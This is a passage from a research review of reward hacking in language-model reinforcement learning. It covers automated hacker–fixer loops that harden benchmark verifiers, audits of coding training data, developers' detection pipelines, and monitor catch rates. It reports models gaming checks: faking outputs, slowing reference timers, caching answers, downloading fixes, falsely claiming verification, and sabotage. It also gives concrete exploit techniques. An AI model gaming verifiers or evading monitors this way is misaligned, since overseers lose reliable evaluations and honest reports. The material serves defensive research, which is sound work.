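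The usual reply is to keep something outside the loop fixed, and the EvoRubrics experiments partly support this. Without the reference rubrics, the policy still improved on the kind of question it trained on, but it did worse than before reinforcement learning on other medical questions and on general instructions. The generator also drifted towards the safety concerns prominent in medical data. But the policy trained on the reference rubrics alone also got worse on the other questions. Only the combination of a fixed reference and a changing rubric improved all three scores, and each setup was run only once.

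An outside anchor cannot correct an error that it also makes. RACE's frozen judge stops the scoring from drifting, but any bias in that judge stays for the whole run. A judge with a built-in bias towards warm closing phrases, like the one Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in their test bed, might keep rewarding those phrases under many different rubrics. In RubricArmor, one model acts as attacker, quality judge and reviewer, so a defect it doesn't recognise could go undetected in all three roles.

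More judges do not necessarily help either. The three frontier judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study came from different companies, yet when given the rubric they preferred answers they had rated worse without it. A panel that checks revisions only by applying the rubric could approve a revision with the same flaw. The panel would be a better check if it also compared a sample of answers without seeing the rubric.

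Li and colleagues evaluated EvoRS by comparing its rewards with blind rankings of answers to the same question. At most checkpoints, EvoRS agreed with the rankings better than the other methods did. They did not use the rankings to decide which changes to accept during training.

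## Can agents find and repair flaws in verifiers automatically?

A verifier is a program, so an agent can read its code, attack it and edit it. Verifier repairs are also easier to check than reward model repairs, because anyone can rerun the old exploit and see whether it still earns the reward. In 2026 several groups built systems that automate both the attack and the repair, either before a policy trains on the tasks or between training runs.

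### How many tasks let an agent cheat?

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common flaws in verifiers are. They gave 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with instructions to pass the verifier without doing the work. The agents could not see the verifier's code. A language model judge discarded the attempts that had solved the task honestly, which left 3,632 hacks on 323 tasks (16% of the tasks). The researchers checked the first 49 of these 323 tasks by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them.

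*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) released the hacks as a dataset. Some of the benchmarks share tasks, so it counted each task once and found 331 of 1,860 hackable. A follow-up paper in October 2026 counted 409 hackable tasks (22%) from the same 3,632 hacks. Nearly all the disagreement concerns the Terminal-Bench family, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 85 to 171. These figures cover only the exploits that three models found in a limited number of attempts, so the true share is probably higher.

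The most common type of hack, which needed no tampering, was to submit something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. It made up 62% of the recorded hacks. The agent made up the expected output in 29%, read the verifier's code or an answer key in 15%, and replaced or altered programs that the verifier relied on in 12%. (One hack can belong to several types.) A single task often had several unrelated flaws. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen sizes, and agents passed it with a fake package, a fake process or a fake program that printed the right answer. Blocking any one of these would have left the other two.

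A monitor could catch many of these hacks, but its success depends heavily on reading the agent's written reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the hacks alongside 2,352 honest attempts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest attempts, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it could read everything and 44% when it saw only the commands and their results. A repaired verifier withholds the reward for a hack whatever the agent writes.

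### Hacker, fixer and solver

The hacker–fixer loop gives three jobs to language model agents, each in its own isolated environment. A solver first attempts the original task up to four times, and the program drops the task if every attempt fails. The loop then repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets three attempts, and the later ones start with a summary of why the earlier ones failed. If all three fail, the loop ends.
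2. The fixer reads the successful hack and edits the verifier or the task's environment to block it. It cannot change the instructions. It can also decide that the "hack" was an honest solution and leave the verifier alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the program keeps the edit. If it fails, the program discards the edit and sends the fixer a record of the failure.

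Without the solver, a fixer could stop every hack by writing a verifier that rejects everything.

The hacker can read the verifier's code, although a policy in training normally cannot. This is meant to make up for the hacker being a weaker model than the ones the verifier will later face. On KernelBench, for example, agents write programs for graphics processors (GPUs), and the reward is

speedup = reference program's time / submitted program's time

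If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the submission takes 5, the speedup is 2. An agent can also raise this ratio by slowing down the reference. A hacker that had read the verifier found this exploit twice on one task, while agents that had not read it did not find it in 49 attempts. After the eighth round, the loop removes access to the verifier's code to check that the result also holds against an attacker who can't see it.

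Many tasks share the same evaluation code, so the researchers added a shared pool of fixes. When a fixer blocks an exploit that would work on other tasks too, it can add the fix to the pool, and the fixers working on those tasks then copy it. After a run on 100 KernelBench tasks, the pool held 171 changes from 45 tasks. The verifier for the first task kept 15 of them, all from work on other tasks.

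### Results on KernelBench and Terminal-Bench

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash as hacker and fixer, then attacked the repaired verifiers with stronger models. In some attacks they gave the model a description of a published exploit. In others it had to find its own. These are the attack success rates, along with the share of honest attempts that passed:

| Test | Before | After |
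|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98%, after an extra repair |
| Terminal-Bench, published exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
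| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench results come from one task, matrix multiplication, because all the tasks in that part of the benchmark use the same verifier. Published exploits still worked 52% of the time with neither code access nor shared fixes, 6% with only shared fixes, and 2% with only code access.

Terminal-Bench is harder to repair because its 77 tasks have little in common. The eight published exploits all interfere with programs that the verifier uses, and the most effective one still worked 73% of the time after the repairs. When the hacker could not read the verifier but the fixers shared a pool, the success rate of the published exploits rose from 43% to 51%, excluding solutions a judge considered honest. The researchers think the hacker never tried this type of attack, so the fixers did not defend against it, and the scripts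 they added gave such attacks more to interfere with.

Some tasks cannot be repaired in their current form. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the task's container, an overwritten file looks the same as one that was simply deleted, so no check of the final state can tell them apart.

### A patch that blocked honest work

To save time on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a program that reran the benchmark's reference solution against each edited verifier. One of the fixers' patches blocked some exploits but also disabled the standard function for loading custom GPU code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The task's instructions demonstrate this function and most honest solutions use it, but the reference solution does not. The reference solution still passed, so the loop accepted the patch, and the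 share of honest attempts that passed fell to zero.

In the eleventh round, one fixer happened to test its patch with a solution that used the function, saw the failure, and narrowed the patch. This brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate back to 94% and Claude Opus 4.7's to 22%. In the next two rounds, the fixer copied the broader patch from the pool again, and both rates returned to zero.

The researchers then showed a fixer one honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest edit that would let that solution pass. With this edit, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's passed, and the attacks still failed. The headline KernelBench result therefore depended on this extra step as well as the loop. The same edit to the fifth-round verifier raised the success rate of Gemini's own attacks from zero to 61%, because that verifier had blocked them only by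 rejecting almost everything.

A language model did act as the solver on Terminal-Bench, but the honest pass rate still fell by 11 points. One task asks the agent to debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. This stopped agents from faking the result, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the objective slightly, such as by adding a standard term to prevent overfitting. One passing solution shows that a task is still possible, but other valid approaches may no longer pass.

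### Moving the verifier out of reach

The difficulty on Terminal-Bench comes partly from where the verifier runs. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, BenchJack, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. After a second agent patched the flaws, the original exploits stopped working on almost every benchmark, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four had become much harder to hack. Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The patches failed on benchmarks where the agent and the evaluator shared an environment. The researchers call these arrangements "design choices to be undone" and not bugs.

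Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this using a fixed set of protections, without searching for exploits. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents completed the tasks about as often as before (83.2% and 82.8%). Protecting the boundary around the evaluator reduced exploits the most, followed by limiting access to files.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) starts by isolating the verifier. A program runs the reference solution once and records which files the solution changes. When an agent later attempts the task, the program copies only those files into a fresh container, where the verifier grades them. The agent therefore can't replace the tools the verifier uses unless they are on the list of copied files. The fixer can edit the verifier and shorten this list.

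An edit now has to pass three checks:

- A reviewing model rejects edits that weaken or hide a test, or that change what counts as finishing the task.
- A program replays a collection of earlier honest solutions, and every one must still pass.
- A fresh solver attempts the task from the original instructions, without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. If its solution passes, the program adds it to the collection.

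On one task, which asks for a command-line image classifier, a fixer had shortened the list of copied files too far. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but the fresh solver's program failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer put the file back and kept its other changes. A single reference solution would have missed the same kind of error on KernelBench. In the new version, the KernelBench fixers share written notes instead of code, and repairs based on those notes are checked separately for each task.

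### One repair or many?

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to repair 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, then had three stronger models attack the repaired tasks, with three attempts per task. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of attempts. In "one-off repair", the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated verifier, and the fixer then responded to all of them in a single edit.

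| Verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Own attacks | With published exploits | After reading the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Isolation only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| One-off repair, with the three checks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| One-off repair, without the checks | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |
| Full loop, up to 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

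Isolation provided most of the protection against published exploits, and without it the full loop only reduced their success rate to 82.0%. Isolation barely affected an attacker who could read the verifier, because that attacker can submit a file that satisfies the tests without doing the task. Repeated repair helped more against this attacker, although about two in three attacks still succeeded.

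Repeated repair works better than one-off repair because the hacker attacks each new version. On a task to fix a bug in an astronomy library, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on. The fixer wrote its own version, and the hacker overwrote that too. The fixer then built the comparison into the tests, and later rounds dealt with made-up answers, skipped tests and early exits. The one-off repair left the first weakness in place because the hacker never attacked its patches. Claude Opus 5, reading the verifier, hacked the one-off version in all three attempts and the repeatedly repaired version in none.

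The comparison is not entirely fair, because the full loop also used far more computing. The researchers estimate that it cost about $1.45 per task in model calls, compared with $0.24 for the one-off repair, and say this limits what they can attribute to repetition. Most of the benefit against Claude's own attacks came in the first five rounds, and their success rate then fell only from 13.1% to 12.1% by round fifteen. The success rate for attacks that used the verifier's code fell from 72.9% to 63.1% over the same rounds and was still falling at the end.

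The three checks raised the success rate of attacks that used the verifier's code from 57.5% to 63.1%, but they also raised the pass rate of honest attempts from 71.2% to 91.2%. Replaying old solutions seems to matter more than the fresh solve. Removing the replay lowered the honest pass rate to 87.6%, while removing the fresh solve barely changed it (91.5%).

The loop also reduced cheating on 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks like those that developers use for training. The success rate of Claude Opus 5's own attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, while the honest pass rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. On KernelBench, the success rate of its own attacks fell from 93.1% to 3.1% with isolation alone and to zero after the loop. However, it could still cheat in 81.1% of attempts after reading the verifier. On one of these tasks, the loop had stopped after three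 failed attacks in a row, but Claude then found that it could move the computation to a processor that the timer did not measure, so the loop can stop while the verifier is still exploitable.

### Checking exploits by running them

Both papers rely on a language model to decide whether an attempt was a hack. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested how reliable such judgements are by running the code. Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that professional developers had checked, in which each task comes with a known correct fix. When an attacker's patch passed the tests, a program checked whether it was the same as the correct fix. If not, a script ran the code with each fix on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan counted the patch as an exploit only if the results differed.

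Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to hack 14 of the 49 tasks, but three of its "exploits" were the correct fix, which leaves 11 (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 57.8%, so the hack rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix, which a policy would not see. Without that excerpt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32.0%, and 31% of its patches that passed the tests were the correct fix. Small bugs often have one obvious repair, so a model looking for the shortest way to pass the tests may find the correct fix.

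Rajan then used a language model to write tests that would block the exploits. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct fix, so they would have penalised honest work. A judge model helped little. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of its verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and 31 of those were correct. In the run without any check on the tests, the judge classed seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Rajan's first version, published in June 2026, relied on the judge's verdicts and reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired. The corrected version also reports that the repair program had read the wrong exploit files for some runs without raising an error.

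Rajan's remedy is to accept a test only if the correct fix passes it and the exploit fails it. Zeng and colleagues check the first condition by running honest solutions against each edit. The hacker's next attack tests the second condition, though less directly.

The same method can examine training data that developers have already used. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from 5,016 recorded attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result in a case the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of the output. Reviewing models judged 6.4% to 10.5% of the 873 to be wrong, but no person checked their verdicts. One wrong fix recognised the tests' random inputs and returned stored answers. A wider search of the data found 324 wrong fixes. For 290 of them, Rajan's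 program wrote a test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails.

How often a passing solution is wrong depends heavily on what counts as wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes new tests for each passing solution and keeps those that the reference solution passes. According to Rajan, it rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, while Rajan found only 0.9% of passing attempts on the same benchmark to be wrong. Yet about 40% of the attempts Rajan tested behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's figure. Rajan counted such a difference as an error only if three models agreed that it was one, so 0.9% is a lower bound. The two studies used different models and attempts, but the gap seems to come mostly from how they treated these differences.

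Manual repair leaves flaws too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still hacked 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the new version.

### Verifiers that reject good work

A hacker looks only for solutions that should fail but pass. Verifiers may reject correct solutions just as often. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of these, the verifier did not match the instructions. One verifier required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, which the instructions did not mention. Other tasks had broken because a package or website had changed, or because the time or memory limit was too tight. The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than ten points.

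In this system agents collect the evidence and propose the repairs, a program reruns the reference solution, and people approve the result. People still do much of the work. The agents flagged 71.4% of the tasks in the final set of repairs, and 57.1% of the tasks they flagged were in that set. A hacker–fixer loop would miss the worst of these tasks, because it excludes any task the solver cannot pass at the start.

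### What a learning policy would change

Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues trained a policy on the repaired tasks. Their attackers were told to cheat and had a few attempts at each task, with no feedback from the final verifier. A policy in training is usually not told to cheat, so it is less likely to look for exploits. But it makes many attempts and receives a reward after each one, so it can learn how the verifier behaves without reading its code. For Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, the success rate relevant to training would probably lie between the 12.1% of an attacker that knows nothing about the verifier and the 63.1% of one that has read it.

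Rare exploits matter more in training than in a benchmark. After the full loop, Claude's own attacks still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 17.6% of the tasks. GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when the rest of the group fails, so a policy that found one of these exploits on a hard task would learn it quickly. Both papers excluded any task that the weaker model could not solve honestly, and those are the tasks where this is most likely.

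Zhong and colleagues argue that the loop would suit training if the hacker came from the same generation of models as the policy, since the two would tend to find the same exploits. This is plausible early in a run, but a policy that has spent thousands of steps on these tasks may no longer resemble the hacker. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the loop could keep repairing verifiers as the policy improves, but leave this to future work. Cost would not rule it out, since repairing 10,000 tasks once at $1.45 to $1.65 each would take roughly $15,000 in model calls. That estimate leaves out some of the calls to the judge and the reviewer.

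It is also unclear how much a better verifier improves a policy trained with it. Rajan cites one project that reported gains after strengthening the tests in several public training sets. Rajan also cites a preregistered experiment with GRPO on short programming problems, where leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

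## How much of this is automatic in large training runs today?

Developers of large models have automated much of the detection of reward hacking. Judges and scripts flag suspicious rollouts during the run, and in some runs a program removes the reward immediately. Changing the environment, verifier or rubric so that the exploit stops working takes longer, and developers mostly describe their own teams doing this.

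Five reports from 2026 give enough detail to compare. *MiMo-V2.6* covers Xiaomi's models of 310 billion and about a trillion parameters. *Beam Model Technical Report* covers a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection, and *IQuest-Q1* covers a 320-billion-parameter model from IQuest Research. *Avalon-M1*, by Zarov, Course and colleagues, covers a 120-billion-parameter model trained at the company General Reasoning to work as a team of agents. *AgentOmnia*, from Huawei Cloud, covers a 30-billion-parameter model.

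| Model | What finds an exploit | Who makes the repair | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6 | An attacking agent before training, then audits and a grader | The team, from the findings | Zero reward at once, most repairs before training |
| Beam | An attacking agent before training, then judges | The team, which updates the judge's rubric and removes tasks | Zero reward at once, new rubrics during the run |
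| IQuest-Q1 | Rules and a language model that audit rollouts | The team, which refines its blocking rules | Confirmed hacks never enter training, new rules apply to later rollouts |
| Avalon-M1 | Scans of the logs every one to three days | The team, in 305 fixes | Later in the same run |
| AgentOmnia | A language model that classifies suspicious high rewards | The team, which refines the reward | After the analysis |

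An agent may have written some of the code that these teams describe as their own repairs.

### Screening tasks before training

Xiaomi's team first removes anything that could reveal an answer, such as build logs, cached copies of the solution and later project history, and cuts each container off from the outside network. An attacking agent then tries exploits from earlier experiments and looks for new ones. It found many that the team had not seen in training and that the cleanup did not cover. The team acted as the fixer in this hacker–fixer loop, making repairs and rerunning the agent until it could no longer exploit any environment.

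For command-line tasks, Reflection gave its attacking agent a list of known kinds of reward hack and had it try to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. The team dropped every task on which the agent succeeded. Dropping a task avoids the risk that a repair adds a check that rejects honest work. But this method needs a large stock of tasks, and it may remove hard-to-verify kinds of task more often than others. Reflection began with several million tasks of all kinds and kept nearly a million, after also filtering for quality and difficulty.

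Xiaomi also tried to correct the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. The team took cases of cheating from early experiments and had the model revise the step where its reasoning went wrong, then continue honestly. The team says training on the corrected examples improved the model's behaviour, but the report gives no figure for the effect.

A clean screening result shows only that one attacker found no flaw. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training but still discovered many kinds of flaw by reading rollouts. They also used a public set of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, and in 519 of them the project's main branch still contained the finished solution. Xiaomi's agent may not have cleared these tasks, but they show how simple a remaining leak can be.

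### Removing the reward as rollouts arrive

In Beam's training, a language model judge checked software and command-line rollouts that had passed their tests for reward hacking. If it found a hack, the program set the correctness score to zero but kept the penalty for length, so the hack received the same reward as an equally long failure. The team updated the judge's rubric as the policy discovered new exploits during the four-week run, which produced over 100 million rollouts.

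The judge saw only the final code, where a fix copied from a later version of the software looks like a good fix, so Reflection had to rely on its cleaned environments to prevent copying. The team also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but kept the result out of the reward. This avoids the problem Baker and colleagues found, that penalising a model's reasoning makes it less revealing.

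Xiaomi's grader sees more. For most coding tasks, it is an agent that examines a whole group of attempts together whenever some passed and others failed. It can read the code and run tests. If it confirms that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, the program sets that attempt's reward to zero and recalculates the group's average. The grader then ranks the remaining passes by quality, and the program gives pass i the new advantage

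A′ᵢ = λ · fᵢ · Aᵢ, with λ = Σ Aⱼ / Σ fⱼAⱼ

where A is the reward minus the group's average, f is a quality factor between 0 and 1, and the sums run over the passing attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts pass honestly, two pass with a leaked answer and four fail. After the correction, the average reward is 0.25 and each honest pass has an advantage of +0.75. If their quality factors are 1 and 0.5, λ is 1.5 / 1.125, or about 1.33, and their advantages become +1.0 and +0.5. The total stays at 1.5, but more of it goes to the better solution.

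The ranking discourages bad behaviour that falls short of outright cheating. When Xiaomi trained without this grader, policies increasingly hid error messages, loosened checks and changed settings in ways that suited only the evaluation. Policies trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise changes. The grader both zeroes hacks and ranks the honest passes, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Grading of all kinds cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget.

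IQuest's software intercepts the agent's commands, blocks attempts to retrieve existing solutions or hidden tests, and tells the agent when it has blocked one. Unlike a hard ban, this can leave the blocked attempt in the log, so the team can check whether the blocking also stops honest work. The team writes the blocking rules from hacks it has observed and refines them as the audits detect more. The audits exclude confirmed hacks from training and can send doubtful cases for further review.

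All these systems need a definition of hacking, and Huawei's examples show that the definition is not always obvious. In one shopping task, the policy invented prices for items that had none and falsely claimed to have verified the total. In another task, which involved choosing suppliers, it reached the same plan as the reference answer but claimed the plan was optimal without ruling out the alternatives. Whether the second case counts as a hack depends on whether the developer wants to reward the correct answer or the reasoning behind it.

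Huawei's system also compares successful and failed rollouts to find behaviour worth rewarding. Malformed tool calls made up as much as 10% of calls in some tasks, and over 70% of them occurred in failed rollouts, so the team proposed a reward for valid formatting. Failed rollouts also tended to repeat the same calls instead of asking for missing information, which suggested a reward for asking. Each such reward is a new proxy that a policy could learn to exploit, for example by asking unnecessary questions.

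### Repairing environments during the run

The most detailed account of repairs during training comes from Zarov and colleagues, who trained on 147 environments. Every one to three days, they extracted a record of each recent rollout and ran four kinds of check:

- They looked for impossible events, such as a task that ended twice or a reward that was not a finite number.
- They measured how many rollouts had crashed.
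- They searched commands and results for known signs of cheating, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from a hosting site.
- They looked for many rollouts with exactly the same score, and reconstructed what the three best rollouts in each environment had built.

The last check works without a description of the exploit. If many rollouts earn an identical score, they may all be giving one fixed answer regardless of input. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format, 53 of 225 rollouts scored exactly 28.74, the score a program earns by printing "error" for every input. That was 75% of the best honest score.

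Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts. The team confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Many of these fixed crashes or grading mistakes, so 305 is not a count of exploits. This table lists the main kinds of problem, and an environment can appear in several rows.

| Problem | Example | Environments fixed |
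|---|---|---|
| The environment returns the answer | Feedback lists the hidden tests by name | 60 |
| The solution is recoverable | Project history contains the fix | 14 |
| The program delegates the work | A "Rust" server starts a Python server | 15 |
| The program stores the answers | A table of outputs for the public tests | 2 |
| A constant answer scores well | Always reporting an error | 16 |
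| The reward favours the wrong behaviour | Reward rises with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Rollouts crash | Memory limits, stalled servers | 49 |
| Grading is wrong or the task is broken | Incorrect reference answers | 34 |

When the team closed one route to reward hacking, the agents often used another. After the team removed the project history from a set of software-repair tasks, 24 of 66 audited rollouts downloaded the fix from GitHub. Those rollouts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some tasks need to download packages, so the team could not disconnect them all from the internet. It instead built a filter, outside the agents' reach, that allows or refuses individual requests. An agent can install ordinary packages but not later versions of the software it is repairing.

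A repair can also be too narrow. One task asks agents to write a C compiler in an environment where an existing compiler, gcc, was available. To catch stored answers, the graders tested each submission on copies of the public programs with different names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on the public programs and stored the outputs under a fingerprint that ignored names and spacing. This matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Deeper changes to the programs, such as adding redundant parentheses, made the stored answers fail on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues consider generating new programs for every test to be the complete solution.

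Some repairs changed the reward formula. In a cryptography task, the agent had to tell valid inputs from invalid ones, and the reward was its accuracy on valid inputs multiplied by its accuracy on invalid ones. A constant answer received nothing because its accuracy on one kind was zero, but a coin flip received 0.5 × 0.5, a quarter of the full reward. One remedy is Youden's J, which adds the two accuracies and subtracts 1. It gives a coin flip 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and a constant answer 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

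These repairs had drawbacks. In 23 environments, the team had to correct checks that blocked honest programs, or graders and output limits that hid results. Zarov and colleagues also warn that recording an environment fault as a zero teaches the policy that its attempt was wrong. They conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", since many problems first became visible in rollouts. But rollouts reveal an exploit only after the policy has used it, and the policy may already have earned reward for it before the fix.

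### What a rate below 2% counts

Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final runs of both models. Each training step included about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% of a step would be about 500 rollouts.

If all the confirmed cases are real hacks, the true rate is at least the detected rate, and equals the detected rate divided by the share of hacks the detector catches. In the *Terminal Wrench* tests, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when it saw the agent's reasoning and 44% when it didn't. At those catch rates, a detected rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 2.4% or 4.5%. Xiaomi's detector may be better or worse than GPT-5.4.

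The definition of reward hacking also matters. Xiaomi's rule sets the reward to zero for answers that came from outside the task or leaked into it. Code that hides its errors to pass a test seems to fall outside that rule, although the grader may rank it lower. The count of one kind of hack can also fall because the policy has switched to another kind, as happened under the penalty in Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game.

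### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI and Anthropic give less detail about how they repair their training environments. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, from October 2026, OpenAI states that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In its safety overview of Astra, it lists grading during reinforcement learning among its improvements. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what such evaluations can show.

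People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused Astra's training for two weeks because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI was still holding back a larger run at the time.

OpenAI has also automated some of the search for unknown problems after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can use people's reactions to detect that a model has misbehaved and work out what went wrong. This could have helped in the goblin affair, but it works only once people are using the model.

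Anthropic has developed a method, called inoculation prompting, for limiting the harm from exploits that nobody blocks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports an experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and to sabotage safety research. When Anthropic's researchers changed the training prompt to say that reward hacking was allowed, the model misbehaved much less in other ways. Strict warnings against hacking made the other misbehaviour worse. Anthropic says it already uses the technique. It does not find or remove exploits, so it complements the other defences.

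### Tests of finished models

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%. Some other models had far higher rates, including 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

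Gray Swan argues that the hacking rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to hack many times a day. If an agent met 100 independent opportunities like those in the benchmark, a rate of 0.8% would give a 55% chance of at least one hack, and a rate of 4.1% would give a 98% chance. Opportunities in ordinary work may be rarer or less tempting than those in the test scenarios.

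The benchmark also measures something broader than earning a reward without doing the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Gray Swan's scenarios as ones where an agent can complete a task honestly or by crossing a stated line, for example by using insecure code or harming another user of a shared service. Beam adopted an insecure fix from an internal forum in 6 of 44 attempts. In a hacking exercise, it never left the permitted area when it could succeed within the rules, but it did so in 4 of 5 attempts when there was no other way to succeed.

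These scores cannot show which defence worked. A finished model's behaviour depends on its original training data, its reinforcement learning tasks and any later safety training, and developers change several of these at once. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the choice of training data to grading. Beam's results are just as hard to interpret, because Reflection's judge looked for hacks in code that had passed its tests, while most of Gray Swan's scenarios tempt the agent to do something else.

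## Can automated discovery keep pace with a learning policy?

People have time to investigate an exploit that takes thousands of training steps to spread, but probably not one that takes fifty. *SimHack*, by Deng and colleagues, cites an August 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace the ability to filter or fix them.

### How much time an audit has

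In an early version of Wong and colleagues' coding task, the starting model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of its answers. The policy learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps, and after training it hacked in about 79% of its answers to test problems. These figures allow a rough estimate of speed if we assume logistic growth, in which an exploit spreads in proportion to how common it already is and how much room it has left. If s is its share of answers, the log-odds then rise in a straight line:

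ln(s / (1 − s)) = starting value + r · (number of steps)

The log-odds are −7.0 when the exploit appears in 0.09% of answers and +1.3 when it appears in 79%. To rise from one to the other in 80 to 100 steps, the growth rate r must be 0.08 to 0.10 per step. At that rate, the exploit's share doubles every 7 to 8 steps while it is rare, and takes 45 to 55 steps to go from 1% to half of all answers. In that experiment, 50 steps took about 45 minutes.

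This calculation is only illustrative. The 79% comes from a test after 200 steps. If the exploit took all 200 steps to reach 79%, the growth rate was about 0.04 and each of these times doubles.

Each step had 256 answers, so an exploit at 1% appears in two or three of them. A reviewer who reads 32 answers at random has a little over a one-in-four chance of seeing it. The chance rises to about 80% once the exploit reaches 5%, but that takes another 16 to 20 steps. The next table shows how common the exploit has become when the repair takes effect, assuming r = 0.09. The delay includes the wait for the next audit and the time to confirm the exploit and change the reward.

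| Delay in steps | Exploit was at 1% when the delay began | Exploit was at 5% when the delay began |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 11% |
| 25 | 9% | 33% |
| 50 | 48% | 83% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.8% |

Larger batches make a rare exploit easier to see, and they also make each step take longer. One of Xiaomi's steps has about 25,000 rollouts, so an exploit used in 1% of them would appear about 250 times. Reflection's run produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. At that pace, 25,000 rollouts take about ten minutes and 50 steps take about eight hours, whereas Zarov and colleagues audited their run every one to three days. However, an exploit may spread much more slowly in a large run, because it usually works in only some of the environments.

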